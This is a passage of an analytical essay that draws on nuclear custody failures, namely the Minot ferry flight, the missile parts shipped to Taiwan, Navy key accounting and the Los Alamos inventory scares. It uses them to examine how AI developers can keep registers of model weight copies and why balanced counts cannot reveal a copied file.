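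Two of the new rules would have made no difference in 2007, because they cover maintenance inspections and G2203 never went to the maintenance bay. One requires each unit to keep a list of mandatory visual inspections, and the other requires someone who is not doing the work to carry them out.

The other is a limit on working hours. People who handle or maintain the weapons may work for at most 12 hours in a row, followed by a rest period with the opportunity for 8 hours of uninterrupted sleep. A commander can extend the shift to 16 hours for an emergency or an unexpected problem such as a broken-down vehicle, but not for an exercise or inspection. The limit would have applied to the team that took G2203 out at 09:12 only if its members had been on duty since the previous evening. Raaberg does not report that they had, although witnesses told him that the handling section often worked through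 lunch and that its chief kept people late.

### Removing the error at its source

Most of these rules are meant to catch an armed pylon after it has been scheduled by mistake. Raaberg also recommended a way to keep it off the schedule. He wanted the munitions squadron to work from a single document that only certain people could alter, with both the squadron commander and the maintenance group commander approving any change. With one document, the supervisors would have had no uncorrected slides to read from, so the handling section would have learned of the swap. Of all the reforms, this one deals most directly with what went wrong, and it would have worked even if every crew had skipped its checks.

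Darnell told the senators that the Air Force had fixed its scheduling procedures in a separate document, Air Force Instruction 21-205. The January rules list that number as a classified instruction on disabling weapons, so he may have cited the wrong number.

A more drastic recommendation was to suspend the ferry flights, unless US Strategic Command needed one for operations and the Secretary of Defense approved it. The Air Force had chosen to fly the missiles because moving them all by road would have taken 24 months instead of 8, and 27,600 more hours of work. Flying also saved $1.6 million. Ending the flights would have prevented another ferry flight from carrying warheads by mistake. A truck could still have left with the wrong pylon, although the extra handling and testing for road shipment would have given people more chances to find out what was inside.

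Raaberg also suggested that the Air Force might one day track weapons by satellite positioning. In 2007, such tracking would have shown G2203 moving from its shelter to the aircraft, its scheduled destination.

The Air Force has since divided the 2008 instruction. Its manual *Nuclear Weapons Maintenance* (2023) covers maintenance and handling, while a separate accountability manual covers custody. According to the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, the 2019 edition of the accountability manual covers the custody and transport of "war reserve" nuclear items, meaning live ones rather than trainers or dummies. By that description, the custody rules would still not have applied to a pylon that everyone believed was inert.

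## Counting the stock: the Taiwan shipment and the inventory reforms

On 25 March 2008, two months after the Air Force issued its new handling rules, the Pentagon disclosed that it had sent four nuclear missile parts to Taiwan in place of helicopter batteries. The parts were Mk 12 forward-section assemblies, which arm and fuse the warhead of a Minuteman III intercontinental missile. They contain no explosive or fissile material, but their design is secret. They had left the United States in August 2006, a year before the Minot flight, and nobody in the American government had noticed.

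Defense Secretary Robert Gates assigned the investigation to Admiral Kirkland Donald, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme. The findings are only partly public. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Shipment of Sensitive Missile Components to Taiwan* lists the senators' briefing on them as closed. In *Donald Report*, Lewis published a redacted copy of Donald's *Investigation into the Shipment of Sensitive Missile Components to Taiwan* (2008), which he had obtained through a freedom of information request. The redactions cover much of the timeline, but the Air University study of both incidents fills in many of the steps.

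### How missile parts became batteries

Spencer and colleagues trace the error to a routine computer run. Twice a year, Air Force software compared each base's stock of parts with its expected needs. In February 2005 it calculated that F.E. Warren, a missile base in Wyoming, needed 11 forward sections and had one, so it ordered ten more. The base received them in March and correctly put them in segregated storage. Four days later an item manager at Hill Air Force Base in Utah, who had been in the job for three months, decided that Warren now had too many and told the base to send four to the Defense Logistics Agency's warehouse at Hill. The agency stores and ships supplies for all the armed services.

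Warren's shipping office packed the documents inside the containers, which was normal for classified parts, but did not mark the stock number on the outside. The receiving staff at Hill were supposed to open the containers, check the contents against the documents, and send back a signed receipt. They left the containers shut, so they did not learn what they had, and they sent no receipt. Nobody at Warren asked why it had not come.

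The parts also went to the unclassified warehouse, and Donald's findings suggest that an outdated address was the reason. After a reorganisation in 1995, the agency gave classified and unclassified deliveries at Hill separate address codes, but the item managers responsible for forward sections never updated the address in the system for returned parts.

Warehouse staff later scanned the barcode on the packaging, but the scan produced no stock number. They still did not look inside, and chose a stock number based on the hazard classification. That number belonged to a helicopter battery.

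Spencer and colleagues call that choice arbitrary, but it may not have been random. The assemblies run on batteries, which could explain a hazard label indicating one. Donald also reports that another forward section was found in unclassified storage under the number of a different battery. It had reached Hill about a year after the first four, by a similar route. The warehouse had therefore recorded missile parts as batteries at least twice, so the fault probably lay in how it received unmarked containers rather than in a freak accident with one delivery.

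In June 2006 the warehouse received an order from Taiwan for four helicopter batteries, and on 1 August it began shipping the containers. (Spencer and colleagues date the shipment to June, but Donald's dates are more precise.) By then the label and the stock record matched, but both were wrong.

### Fourteen months of complaints

Three of the containers reached a Taiwanese aviation depot in Tainan on 25 October 2006 and the fourth on 9 November. Taiwan's military had them for about 17 months.

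Donald dates the first written discrepancy report, the standard form for a wrong delivery, to 19 January 2007. The US Army office that manages foreign sales followed up on 5 June, later than the rules allowed. The Defense Logistics Agency had the report from January 2007 but did not resolve it until March 2008. Before resolving it, the agency authorised disposal of the goods without establishing what they were. Donald thought the agency's handling of the report could have exposed the parts' secrets.

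Accounts differ on how much Taiwan had told the Americans. Randolph wrote in the Air Force's own announcement, *DOD officials identify error in shipment to Taiwan*, that the Taiwanese had reported receiving four nose cones. According to Arms Control Today's *Taiwan Fuse Shipment Reveals Nuclear Security Gaps*, they said only that the batteries had not come. The second account fits better with Pentagon official Ryan Henry's statement to reporters that his department had assumed it had sent the wrong type of battery. In either case, the Taiwanese knew that something was wrong, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that they had put the containers into storage.

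The assumption was natural, because the stock record showed that Hill had shipped batteries. A complaint about batteries seemed to mean that the customer wanted a different kind. At Minot, the assistant chief of the handling section had made much the same mistake when he checked a supervisor's objection against the faulty schedule. In both cases, staff trusted the document over a person who had better information. A photograph of the goods shipped from Hill would have revealed the error, since the fuses look nothing like the batteries, as Air Force Secretary Michael Wynne admitted.

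American officials in Taiwan finally secured the parts on 21 March 2008 and returned them to Hill four days later. Investigators compared them with three assemblies that had never left American custody. Gates said the investigators found no evidence that anyone had compromised them.

### Why the counts did not find them

The four assemblies sat at Hill for about 16 months before they left for Taiwan. That was long enough for at least five quarterly reconciliations, but apparently none included them. Arms Control Today reported that EG&G's contract to run the warehouse let it leave excess and obsolete material out of the reconciliations, and Warren had sent the parts as excess. In May 2007, when the assemblies were already in Taiwan, Air Force auditors found that 20 of 21 stock lines they sampled at Hill were not properly accounted for.

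Including them in a count might have changed nothing, because a clerk who read the labels would have counted four batteries and found four in the record.

The shipping paperwork contained evidence of the mistake. Warren had sent four forward sections that Hill never acknowledged receiving, and Hill had gained four batteries that no supplier had delivered. Anyone who compared shipments with receipts should have found both discrepancies.

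Donald found several reasons why nobody did. The Air Force's supply software produced shipping records in the wrong format, and staff had to correct thousands of them by hand before a shipment would show up as in transit. Hill kept a file of the classified deliveries it expected, but the file was not in date order and clerks did not remove the notices for goods that had arrived, so an overdue delivery would not have stood out.

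At Malmstrom, a missile base in Montana, the supply squadron carried out only one of the required half-yearly counts in the weapons storage area, and did not record it. In a climate-controlled room at Hill's missile maintenance group, the investigators photographed a part inside a container tagged "EMPTY".

The contractor nevertheless had an impressive figure for its accuracy, one classified shipping error in every 180,000 transactions. It had worked this out from the discrepancy reports that customers sent in. But Air Force auditors had found in 2005 that bases failed to file such reports 61% of the time they should have. If customers of the warehouse reported errors at the same rate, only 39% of them would appear in the figure, and the real rate would be nearer

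180,000 × 0.39 ≈ 70,000

or one error in every 70,000 transactions. Even this correction covers only errors that a recipient noticed. A misfiled part that stays on the shelf generates no complaint at all, so the four assemblies would have counted as a success until somebody ordered a battery.

The failure at Hill differed from the one at Minot because the record itself was wrong. At Minot, the tracking software correctly listed nuclear warheads on the pylon, and a controller who looked it up would have stopped the tow. Looking up the containers at Hill would have reinforced the error. Several crews also had orders to inspect the Minot pylon within a day and a half, whereas a box in a warehouse can sit for years with no reason for anyone to open it. Better handovers would have helped when the containers arrived in 2005, but once the false record existed, only a check of the contents could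 correct it. The equivalent check for a model file is to recompute its hash from the stored data, because a file name or database entry only labels the data and may not match it.

### The register that the Air Force gave up

The Air Force once had a system that might have caught the mistake. From the late 1970s until at least 1996, a nuclear weapons directorate in San Antonio, Texas, ran a central database of nuclear parts, which included serial numbers for the parts that had them. The directorate had its own warehouse and specialist staff, and it managed 11,796 kinds of item, including the Mk 12 forward section.

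The system deteriorated in stages. In 1995 a federal commission recommended closing the San Antonio logistics centre, and the Air Force divided the directorate's work among other sites. A memorandum of July 1999 abolished the special category for nuclear parts and moved them into general supply. In October 2001 the missile bases received instructions to transfer any remaining stock from the officer accountable for nuclear munitions to the ordinary base supply office. Donald wrote that the commands responsible for these decisions did not appreciate their effect on the system as a whole.

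General supply was a poor place for such parts. In *DoD News Briefing with Secretary Gates from the Pentagon* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2008), Gates explained that the supply system exists to move large quantities of mostly cheap goods, and that mistakes happen in it. Losing track of one box in many thousands is tolerable for batteries but not for these parts.

The longer-lasting damage was to the historical record. Donald concluded that the Air Force could not say exactly how many Mk 12 forward sections it should have, because its records of how many it had made, used up, disposed of and kept were all incomplete. Even if staff counted every section, they would not know whether the total was right.

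### The worldwide count

After the parts came back, Gates ordered the Air Force, the Navy and the Defense Logistics Agency to count all their nuclear weapons and nuclear weapons-related materiel (NWRM), the sensitive parts of nuclear weapon systems other than warheads. They had to physically check each item by serial number, so a matching total was not enough.

On 2 May 2008, acting on Donald's early advice, he also told the Air Force to reconstruct the history of its Minuteman III forward sections, including how many it had acquired and expended. The reconstruction would establish what the Air Force should have had, for comparison with the count of what it did have. The deadline was 25 May, which left little time given the state of the records.

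Gates told reporters on 5 June that the counts were complete and that officials were evaluating the results, but he did not give totals. Donald, who worked separately from the counting teams, reported the four assemblies in Taiwan, the one filed under another battery number, and an unspecified number of other improperly controlled missile components.

At the same briefing Gates announced that the Air Force's civilian and military heads had resigned. He also asked James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, to lead a task force on nuclear weapons management. In September the Air Force disciplined 15 officers, six of them generals, over the Taiwan findings, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing with Acting Secretary Donley and Gen. Schwartz* (2008).

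### Positive inventory control

By the time Schlesinger's group reported, the Air Force was already replacing the supply system's controls with a system it called positive inventory control. *The Air Force's Nuclear Mission* (Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons Management, 2008) explains that under this system someone responsible should be able to say at any moment where an item is and what state it is in, throughout storage, movement, maintenance, use and disposal.

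The task force contrasted positive inventory control with ordinary inventory management, which follows the movement of huge numbers of items without accounting for each one. For example, a supply clerk needs to know only how many forward sections a base has, but positive inventory control requires someone to know which specific ones are there.

| Part of the system | General supply | Positive inventory control | Likely effect in 2005 |
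|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Stock number for each type of part | Serial number for each part | Four particular assemblies show as overdue at Hill |
| Storage and shipping | Defense Logistics Agency | Air Force, for the part's whole life | Parts stay out of a warehouse full of batteries |
| History | Incomplete records | Records from acquisition to disposal | Auditors can work out how many parts should exist |
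| Staff | Item managers with many kinds of goods | Specialists with far fewer items | Less chance that a beginner decides alone |

The Air Force began taking its nuclear parts back from the Defense Logistics Agency in June 2008 and planned to finish by 31 October. This removed one handover between organisations and put the parts in the care of people who handled little else. But the Air Force could have made the same mistakes. Donald found that its own supply squadrons at Warren, Malmstrom and Minot had made receiving errors like those at Hill. Staff in the storage areas at all three bases also used containers whose outside labels were unrelated to the contents.

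Tracking parts by serial number addresses the failure more directly. If the old database had still been running in 2005, it should have shown that four assemblies had left Warren and had no recorded arrival, whatever label the warehouse put on the boxes. Someone would still have had to notice the gap and follow it up, and Warren's staff had not followed up the missing receipt. But a secret part with no recorded location is harder to overlook or explain away than a missing receipt.

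The task force also wanted to change the job title from item manager to something like "asset accountability specialist". It admitted that this was minor, but argued that people who account for individual nuclear parts need a different outlook from people who keep shelves full, and that a separate title would help them develop it.

### Deciding what counts as a nuclear part

Positive inventory control applies only to parts defined as NWRM. The Pentagon's working definition in 2008 covered assemblies and subassemblies that make up, or could make up, a nuclear weapon considered separately from its delivery vehicle. It also included equivalent training devices, which was sensible because they are what people are most likely to confuse with weapons.

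The definition left out parts that belong to the missile or aircraft, for example, as Schlesinger's task force noted, the guidance sections of intercontinental missiles and the code enabling switches on aircraft. The task force recommended a second category for these parts, with its own code and the same controls, and asked the Air Force to certify a list of them by September 2009. A longer list protects more parts but gives the specialists more to track, and too long a list would take them back towards the system they had just left. A developer faces a similar choice about which compressed or partly trained versions of a model to include in its records.

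### Whether the reforms would last

The task force judged in September 2008 that the new system "should be able" to account for all nuclear-related materiel throughout the supply chain. This was a forecast, since the Air Force had not finished moving the stock. The task force also supported a plan to check this materiel during regular nuclear surety inspections, and urged the Air Force to keep looking for weaknesses itself.

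Earlier warnings had not always led to fixes. Since 2002, Air Force auditors, the Defense Department's Inspector General and others had reported weak inventory control at the logistics centres and depots. The faults included not resolving unconfirmed shipments, not opening containers and not filing discrepancy reports. The Taiwan error began with the first two. In July 2005, a few months after the assemblies reached Hill, the Air Force Audit Agency reported that EG&G was not filing discrepancy reports when it should. The remedy was to ask the Defense Logistics Agency to follow the procedure. In 2008, Donald's team found that EG&G was still not filing the reports.

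Donald thought this was typical. Units corrected the fault an inspector had found, usually with a briefing or extra training, and did not ask what had caused it. They also shared lessons poorly. When his team asked the two organisations at Hill that managed and maintained the missile parts how they had responded to the Minot flight, both said nobody had sent them a report on it. Meanwhile, a 24-member steering group was tracking about 130 corrective actions from that incident, and Donald recommended reviewing the list again for underlying causes.

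In 2012, after more than 100 interviews with officers, officials and congressional staff, Spencer and colleagues were still not satisfied with the corrective actions. Senior officers told them that the most significant ones did not address the best-documented failures. Most participants also objected to how the Air Force had divided responsibility, with a new Global Strike Command operating the nuclear forces while Air Force Materiel Command maintained, stored and kept custody of the weapons. Participants thought this arrangement violated unity of command and could not last.

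Schlesinger's task force had recommended a similar division, in which a separate organisation would run the storage areas and issue weapons to the bomber and missile units, formally transferring accountability each time. This helps custody because the storekeeper and the user answer to different commanders, and each has a reason to check what the other signs. The critics worried about a commander having to answer for weapons that other people look after. Both concerns are reasonable, but the storage and flight-line crews at Minot already belonged to one wing, and having a shared commander did not prevent the error.

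The interviews record what experienced insiders thought of the organisation, but they cannot show whether the serial numbers in the database match the parts on the shelves. Checking that requires sampling in two directions. An auditor can find missing parts by picking serial numbers from the database and looking for the parts. To find misfiled parts, the auditor has to open warehouse containers at random and look up their contents in the database. At Hill before August 2006, the second check could have found the four assemblies even if the database had no record of them.

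## Why a balanced count cannot show that a file was copied

A careful count, like the worldwide one Gates ordered in 2008, can reveal a missing missile part because a part sent to Taiwan is no longer on its shelf in Utah. A thief who copies a model file leaves the original in place, so even a careful count can balance after the theft.

### The inventory equation

An auditor works out what a store should contain and compares that with what a count finds there. The gap is the inventory difference:

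inventory difference = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing count

The first three terms give the amount that should be present. The NRC, which regulates civilian nuclear material in the United States, calls this the book inventory and defines the inventory difference as the book inventory minus the physical inventory.

Suppose that a store has 100 warheads after one count. None arrive and the records show no shipments, but six leave without anyone writing it down. The next count finds 94:

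100 + 0 − 0 − 94 = 6

If the staff count by serial number, they also learn which six are gone. With a count every six months, the absence could go unnoticed for anywhere from a day to almost six months, depending on when the warheads left. If all dates are equally likely, the average delay is half the interval, or three months. Monthly counts would reduce it to about two weeks.

The flight from Minot fits the same equation. If nobody at Barksdale had checked the missiles with a flashlight, the next count at Minot should have shown a difference of 6, because six warheads were missing. A count at Barksdale that included looking inside the missiles would have found six more warheads than its records listed, a difference of −6. An auditor who checked only the combined total for the two bases would have found a difference of zero.

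The equation works because physical things do not multiply or vanish. Plants that handle nuclear material as powder or liquid also use it, but they measure quantities instead of counting items, so small differences are normal because of measurement error. The federal rule published by FindLaw requires some of these plants to take a physical inventory at least every nine months. They must investigate and report a difference if, among other conditions, it is more than three times its standard error, a measure of the expected error. Warheads and files are counted in whole numbers, so any difference other than zero needs an explanation.

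### Twelve copies of a model

Now take a developer whose weight register, the internal record of where every copy is stored, lists 12 copies of a model. A thief reads one of them over the network and writes it to a machine outside the company. At the next count, the staff find all 12 copies, each with the correct hash:

12 + 0 − 0 − 12 = 0

There are now 13 copies in the world, and the records balance. Counting more often would not help, because a developer that counted every hour would find a difference of zero each time. The extra copy would show up as a difference of −1 on the thief's machine, but the developer cannot count there.

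Counting does reveal some other errors. Suppose that the developer retires a server and records the deletion of its copy, but nobody carries out the deletion. A deletion reduces the stock as a shipment would, so the records now allow for 11 copies and the count finds 12:

12 + 0 − 1 − 12 = −1

The same arithmetic covers several other things that could happen to the 12 copies.

| Event | Copies on record | Copies found | Difference |
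|---|---|---|---|
| A thief carries off a drive with the only copy on it | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| A thief copies the file to an outside machine | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| An employee leaves an unrecorded copy on a company test server | 12 | 13 | −1 |
| Staff record a deletion but do not carry it out | 11 | 12 | −1 |
| An employee moves a copy to another company server without recording it | 12 | 12 | 0 |

If a thief takes a drive, it will be missing from the inventory, just as a stolen warhead would be. If someone moves a file to another device without recording it, the count still balances, but staff can find the move by checking each device against the register, because a listed device will have no copy and an unlisted one will. If a thief copies the file to an outside machine, staff will find nothing wrong even with this check, because every listed device still holds its copy.

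In the test server example, the count of 13 assumes that somebody searched that server. If staff visited only the 12 devices in the register, they would find 12 copies and miss the stray one. To look for stray copies, they would have to search every system the developer controls, including backups and employees' workstations, for compressed versions as well as exact matches. Reconciliation can detect unregistered copies, missing copies and deletions that did not happen within those systems, but it cannot detect copies elsewhere. To detect those, the developer needs evidence of the copying itself or of the model's use outside, which tools such as egress limits and watermarks are meant to provide.

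A difference of zero is therefore evidence that a developer's records are accurate, but it gives no evidence about whether anyone else has the model.

Twelve is also few enough to count easily. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, points out that developers usually train a frontier model with many instances of the weights on different hardware and save numerous intermediate versions. The Air Force tries to keep its stock fixed during a count. A developer would have to pause the training run to do the same.

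### How the US Navy accounts for keys

Armed forces already keep custody records for secrets that people can copy, such as the cryptographic keys that equipment uses to scramble and unscramble messages. Someone who copies a key and has suitable equipment can read the messages, while the rightful owner still has the key and may suspect nothing. The U.S. Navy's *Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) Policy and Procedures* (2017) covers keys on paper, on tape and in electronic files.

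The Navy bases its control on a continuous chain of custody receipts, as the Air Force does for warheads. A central office keeps records of the material. Each item has an *accounting legend code*, which NIST defines as a number indicating the minimum accounting controls for that item.

| Code | Form | Minimum accounting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical | Central office tracks it by serial number from production to destruction |
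| 2 | Physical | Central office tracks it by quantity from production to destruction |
| 4 | Physical | Central office records the first receipt; the local unit then tracks it by quantity |
| 6 | Electronic | Central office tracks it from production to destruction |
| 7 | Electronic | The unit that generated it tracks it |

The codes are separate from secrecy classifications, which determine how people store and handle an item. The codes determine how people account for it, so even an unclassified item can have code 1.

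Most electronic keys have no serial number. The U.S. Navy reserves accounting numbers for electronic keys designated "copy none, move once". Its manual gives no reason, but an obvious one is that copying a file also copies any number inside it. Like the hash of a model file, the number therefore can't distinguish the original from a copy.

The Navy does allow copying. A commanding officer may authorise copies of a key to meet an operational need. Sending copies of code 1 keys to another command normally requires permission from the authority that controls the key, although in an emergency the officer can make the copies first and report them later. Staff must work from the original, and they give each copy of a code 1 key a number derived from it. The first copy of item 123456 becomes 3456001 and the next becomes 3456002. Loading a paper key into a computer counts as copying too. (The manual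 extends this numbering to code 6, which is hard to square with its statement that most electronic keys have no number.)

An auditor can use these numbers to trace every authorised copy, but a spy's photograph of a key sheet would have no number. For the most sensitive keys, those used for nuclear command and control, the Navy forbids any reproduction rather than relying on numbering.

The witnessing rules are stricter for paper keys than for electronic ones. Destroying paper keys requires a witness, and a sample memorandum in the manual treats two accounting reports as incomplete because two people had not signed them. Creating an electronic version of a code 1 key requires a generation report to the central office, but the manager of a unit's keys need not supervise or witness the transfer or receipt of an electronic key. Any qualified person with authorised access can do it. Most units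 that generate, send or receive electronic keys must keep a log.

Under the manual, if staff record a physical key as destroyed and then discover that they still have it, they must report the mistake outside their command within 72 hours so that the central office can help return the key to the records. Destroying a physical key late is also a reportable incident, but for most electronic keys the unit only has to document the delay internally.

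The rules for suspected losses are the most useful part for a developer. The Navy counts its keys twice a year, but it does not treat a complete count as proof that a key is still secret. If a missing key turns up, evaluators assess it as compromised unless they can be sure it was secure the whole time. They do the same with a key that staff believe they destroyed but have no record of destroying. When an unauthorised person has been near a key, evaluators ask whether they had the ability and opportunity to learn its contents.

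A sample incident report in the manual follows this approach. On a fictional ship, two people should have been present at a container of keys, but one had left and the container was not properly locked, so the other had access to it alone for about ten minutes. A full inventory found every item present and intact, but the ship still reported the incident.

A developer could adopt the same presumption and treat a model as stolen whenever an unauthorised person had enough access and time to copy it. This would produce more alarms than a rule based on missing files, and many would be false. The Navy can be strict because it can replace its keys. Most keys expire on a schedule, often after a day, a week or a month, and the controlling authority can order an early change after a compromise. A thief can still use an old key to read old messages, but not new ones. A developer cannot cancel stolen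 model weights in this way. The copy works as well a year later as on the day of the theft, and loses value only as better models appear.

The key system is therefore a good precedent for judging possible exposure, but a poor one for deciding what to do next. Its rules also do not show how carefully sailors follow them. The Air Force's rules required payload checks at Minot too, but personnel did not carry them out properly.

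### The Los Alamos disks that never existed

In July 2004 an inventory at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, found that two disks were missing. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Abraham Directs McSlarrow to Take Personal Charge of Security Inquiry* (2004), the disks held classified data and belonged to the laboratory's Weapons Physics Directorate. A search and another inventory did not find them.

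The laboratory had reason to take this seriously. The Sun Journal reported that an inventory the previous December had not accounted for ten weapons-programme disks, and that another disk had been reported missing in May. Physics Today's *Los Alamos halts work in wake of apparent security breach* (2004) reports that the director stopped nearly all work at the laboratory on 15 July. AIP's *Abraham and Domenici on Los Alamos Investigation* (2004), published on 26 July, reports that Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham had called for the entire department to stop working with classified removable media.

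In mid-August the press reported that the disks had never existed. The Energy Department confirmed this in January 2005. Its review, as reported in CBS News' *'Missing' Nuke Disks Never Existed*, concluded that staff had recorded bar codes for two disks that nobody had created, and a separate FBI investigation supported the finding.

The NNSA, the Energy Department agency that oversees the weapons laboratories, still cut the University of California's fee for running the laboratory that year to $2.9 million out of a possible $8.7 million (NNSA 2005). Its administrator, Linton Brooks, called the weaknesses in controlling classified material "absolutely unacceptable" even though nothing had gone missing. The disks were only part of the reason for the cut, because Brooks was even more concerned about safety failures that came to light at about the same time.

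In terms of the inventory equation, the laboratory had recorded two receipts that never took place. Suppose, for illustration, that it really had 98 disks:

98 + 2 − 0 − 98 = 2

The result would be the same if the laboratory had once had 100 disks and a spy had taken two. A positive difference shows only that the records don't match the shelves, and investigators took months to establish whether the records were wrong or disks were missing.

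A developer could easily make the same mistake with weights. If its software adds an entry to the register when somebody schedules a transfer, every failed transfer will leave an entry for a copy that does not exist. Adding the entry only after the file has arrived and its hash matches would prevent this. Otherwise staff could become so used to tracing missing copies to clerical errors that they don't look hard when a copy is missing because someone stole the drive.

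The shutdown did lead to better counting elsewhere. The department's sites had to complete full inventories before they could resume work with classified media. In August, NNSA (2004) announced that the inventory at its Albuquerque offices had found a discrepancy involving three electronic copies of a classified document.

In two earlier cases at Los Alamos, someone copied information or may have done so. In 2000, two hard drives containing nuclear secrets disappeared from a guarded vault and later turned up behind a copy machine. According to *Another Computer Hard Drive is Missing at Los Alamos*, by the watchdog group POGO, this loss led the laboratory to require bar codes on stored drives and sign-out sheets. Those measures help staff find a drive. Once the two drives were back, a count would have balanced, but it could not have shown whether someone had copied them while they were out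 of the vault. Under the Navy's rule for keys, evaluators would have assumed that someone had copied them.

The laboratory's other case, which became public in 1999, involved real copying, unlike the inventory alarm over two disks that did not exist. Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there, admitted copying classified files and pleaded guilty to mishandling classified information, though prosecutors never charged him with espionage. According to the Sun Journal, he said he had disposed of the copies on site, but they were never found. Copying the files left the originals in place, so counting the originals would not have exposed it. A count also could not confirm afterwards that the copies were gone.

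### Does copying defeat the comparison?

Some researchers doubt that much can be learned about software from nuclear experience. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, includes the intangibility of AI among the differences from nuclear technology that writers often acknowledge. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) accepts a comparison between AI chips and the centrifuges that enrich uranium, since both are physical equipment that governments can try to control. But it finds no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of model weights, which would let a person with moderate expertise avoid the enormous amount of computation needed for training.

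Barnett argues that once a developer has trained a model, it may be impossible to prove to other countries that every copy is gone, even if it is. Tamper-proof logs of training would not be enough, because someone could still extract the weights from signals that leak out of the hardware, such as its power use. The developer could do this more easily than an outsider. He calls verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem.

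His argument concerns a country that suspects its rival of cheating. A company tracking its own copies has an easier task because it does not have to convince anyone of its honesty. It still has to allow for dishonest employees, and it cannot prove that no stolen copy exists. The objection is right about counting, as the worked example with 12 copies shows.

The failures at Minot, however, were in identification and handover, and both can also go wrong with files. Imagine a developer means to send a cloud provider a small test model, but an engineer attaches the weights of its most advanced model under the test model's name. The provider then stores the file with only the light protection appropriate for a test model. If the two companies compare the file's hash with the register before the transfer, they will find the error, and more reliably than a tired airman could by inspecting a missile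 with a flashlight. This check works regardless of how many other copies exist.

Copying is a reason to be stricter about handovers. A warhead sent to the wrong base leaves an empty space, so the next half-yearly count should reveal the error even if every crew misses it. A file sent to the wrong company stays on the sender's server, so the sender's count still balances. Unless the recipient notices, the check at the handover may be the only chance to catch the mistake.

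Recovery is also harder for model weights than for warheads. Once the six warheads were back in a secure shelter, the Air Force could be certain that nobody at Barksdale had kept one. If a cloud provider deletes weights sent to it by mistake, the sender has only the provider's logs and assurance that no copy remains.

The reply therefore holds for honest mistakes during official transfers. It does little against a thief, who will not submit a stolen file for a hash check. Nobody knows how the risk divides between mistakes and theft, and the one or two irreversible leaks of leading models that RAND knew of by 2024 are too few for an estimate. The literature review makes the sensible point that nuclear weapons and AI need not be identical for the comparison to be useful, and that we also learn something when we find that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. A developer can therefore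 adopt the military's handover checks without treating a balanced count as evidence against theft.

Developers could also make weights a little more like warheads by limiting where they are held. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping a model's weights, during both training and use, in a small number of physical locations, such as the data centre that trained it and perhaps a few others, so that another party can monitor how the developer uses the model. A count inside those buildings still could not reveal a copy outside them, but there would be few exits to guard. Spreading the model across several cloud providers would add more. The proposal depends on security that can withstand the developer's own insiders and that the other party can verify. According to the paper, protection against the most capable states could take many years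 to build.

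## Registers of weight copies: what they record and what the rules require

A developer that wants to keep its model in only a few places first has to know where it is now, which the weight register records. The example register above had 12 entries, but a real one would need many more, because ordinary engineering work produces copies at almost every stage of a model's development and use.

### Where the copies come from

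| Kind of copy | Purpose | Usual place | Why a register might miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoint | Restarting a training run after a crash | Storage beside the training machines | Software saves many of them automatically |
| Backup | Recovery after a failure | Separate storage, often at another site | Staff rarely open it |
| Serving replica | Answering users' requests | Memory of the chips that run the model | Replicas come and go with demand |
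| Cache | Loading the model faster | Disks close to those chips | Software creates it without a request from staff |
| Compressed version | Cheaper operation | Serving machines | It has a different size and hash |
| Fine-tuned version (trained further for one purpose) | Research or a special product | Research or serving machines | It has a different hash and often a different name |
| Evaluator's copy | Outside testing | The evaluator's own machines | It is outside the developer's network |

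RAND divides the risky copies into two groups. Some are deliberate, such as backups and research teams' local copies, but the security team doesn't know about them or hasn't protected them properly. Others are accidental, such as leftover training checkpoints or a researcher's temporary copy, and have been forgotten. RAND's examples involve ordinary data rather than model weights. A thief took a laptop on which an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs kept records on 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel. Attackers found backups of Uber's user databases in a less secure environment. Neither theft required breaking into the main database.

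A replica in a chip's memory disappears when the machine shuts down, so a developer might reasonably leave it out of the register, but it can still leak. In January 2024 researchers disclosed a flaw in some graphics chips that let one program read data another had left in the chip's memory, possibly including model weights. A sensible compromise is to register each group of machines that may load the model, rather than every replica.

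### One developer's clouds

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies on several other companies for its computing. It trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs (Anthropic, 2026). In a separate announcement with Amazon, Anthropic said customers can get Claude through the three largest cloud platforms, which belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

The filings for Anthropic's stock market listing show that it owes Google a minimum of $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even if it never uses all the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). The company owns comparatively little. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) compares the $482 million it spent on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 with the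 $321.4 billion of leases it had signed that had not yet started. The company may come to own more, since *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that it also plans to set up its own data centres.

These documents don't give the location of any weights. Several of these companies probably host copies, because a machine needs the weights to run a model. But a contract for computing power doesn't show which models run on it, and an entry in a cloud platform's catalogue doesn't prove that the platform's own machines run the model. Only Anthropic's internal records could show where the copies are.

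OpenAI described a simpler arrangement in October 2023. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, it said it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary and unreleased models outside OpenAI and Microsoft. A register of those weights therefore needed to cover two organisations.

A developer that uses several hosts also has more deletions to track. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that Anthropic also rents capacity from SpaceX under two agreements that either side can end on 90 days' notice. Either side could give notice on the first in January 2027, which would end that capacity by early April. Before then, Anthropic would have to delete any weights on those machines and record each deletion. A developer with an incomplete register would have to work out what it had stored there within those three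 months.

### Identifying a copy

Many legitimate copies of a model are not exact, so they don't share the original's hash. The hash changes when engineers compress the model, convert it for another type of chip, split it into pieces or encrypt it.

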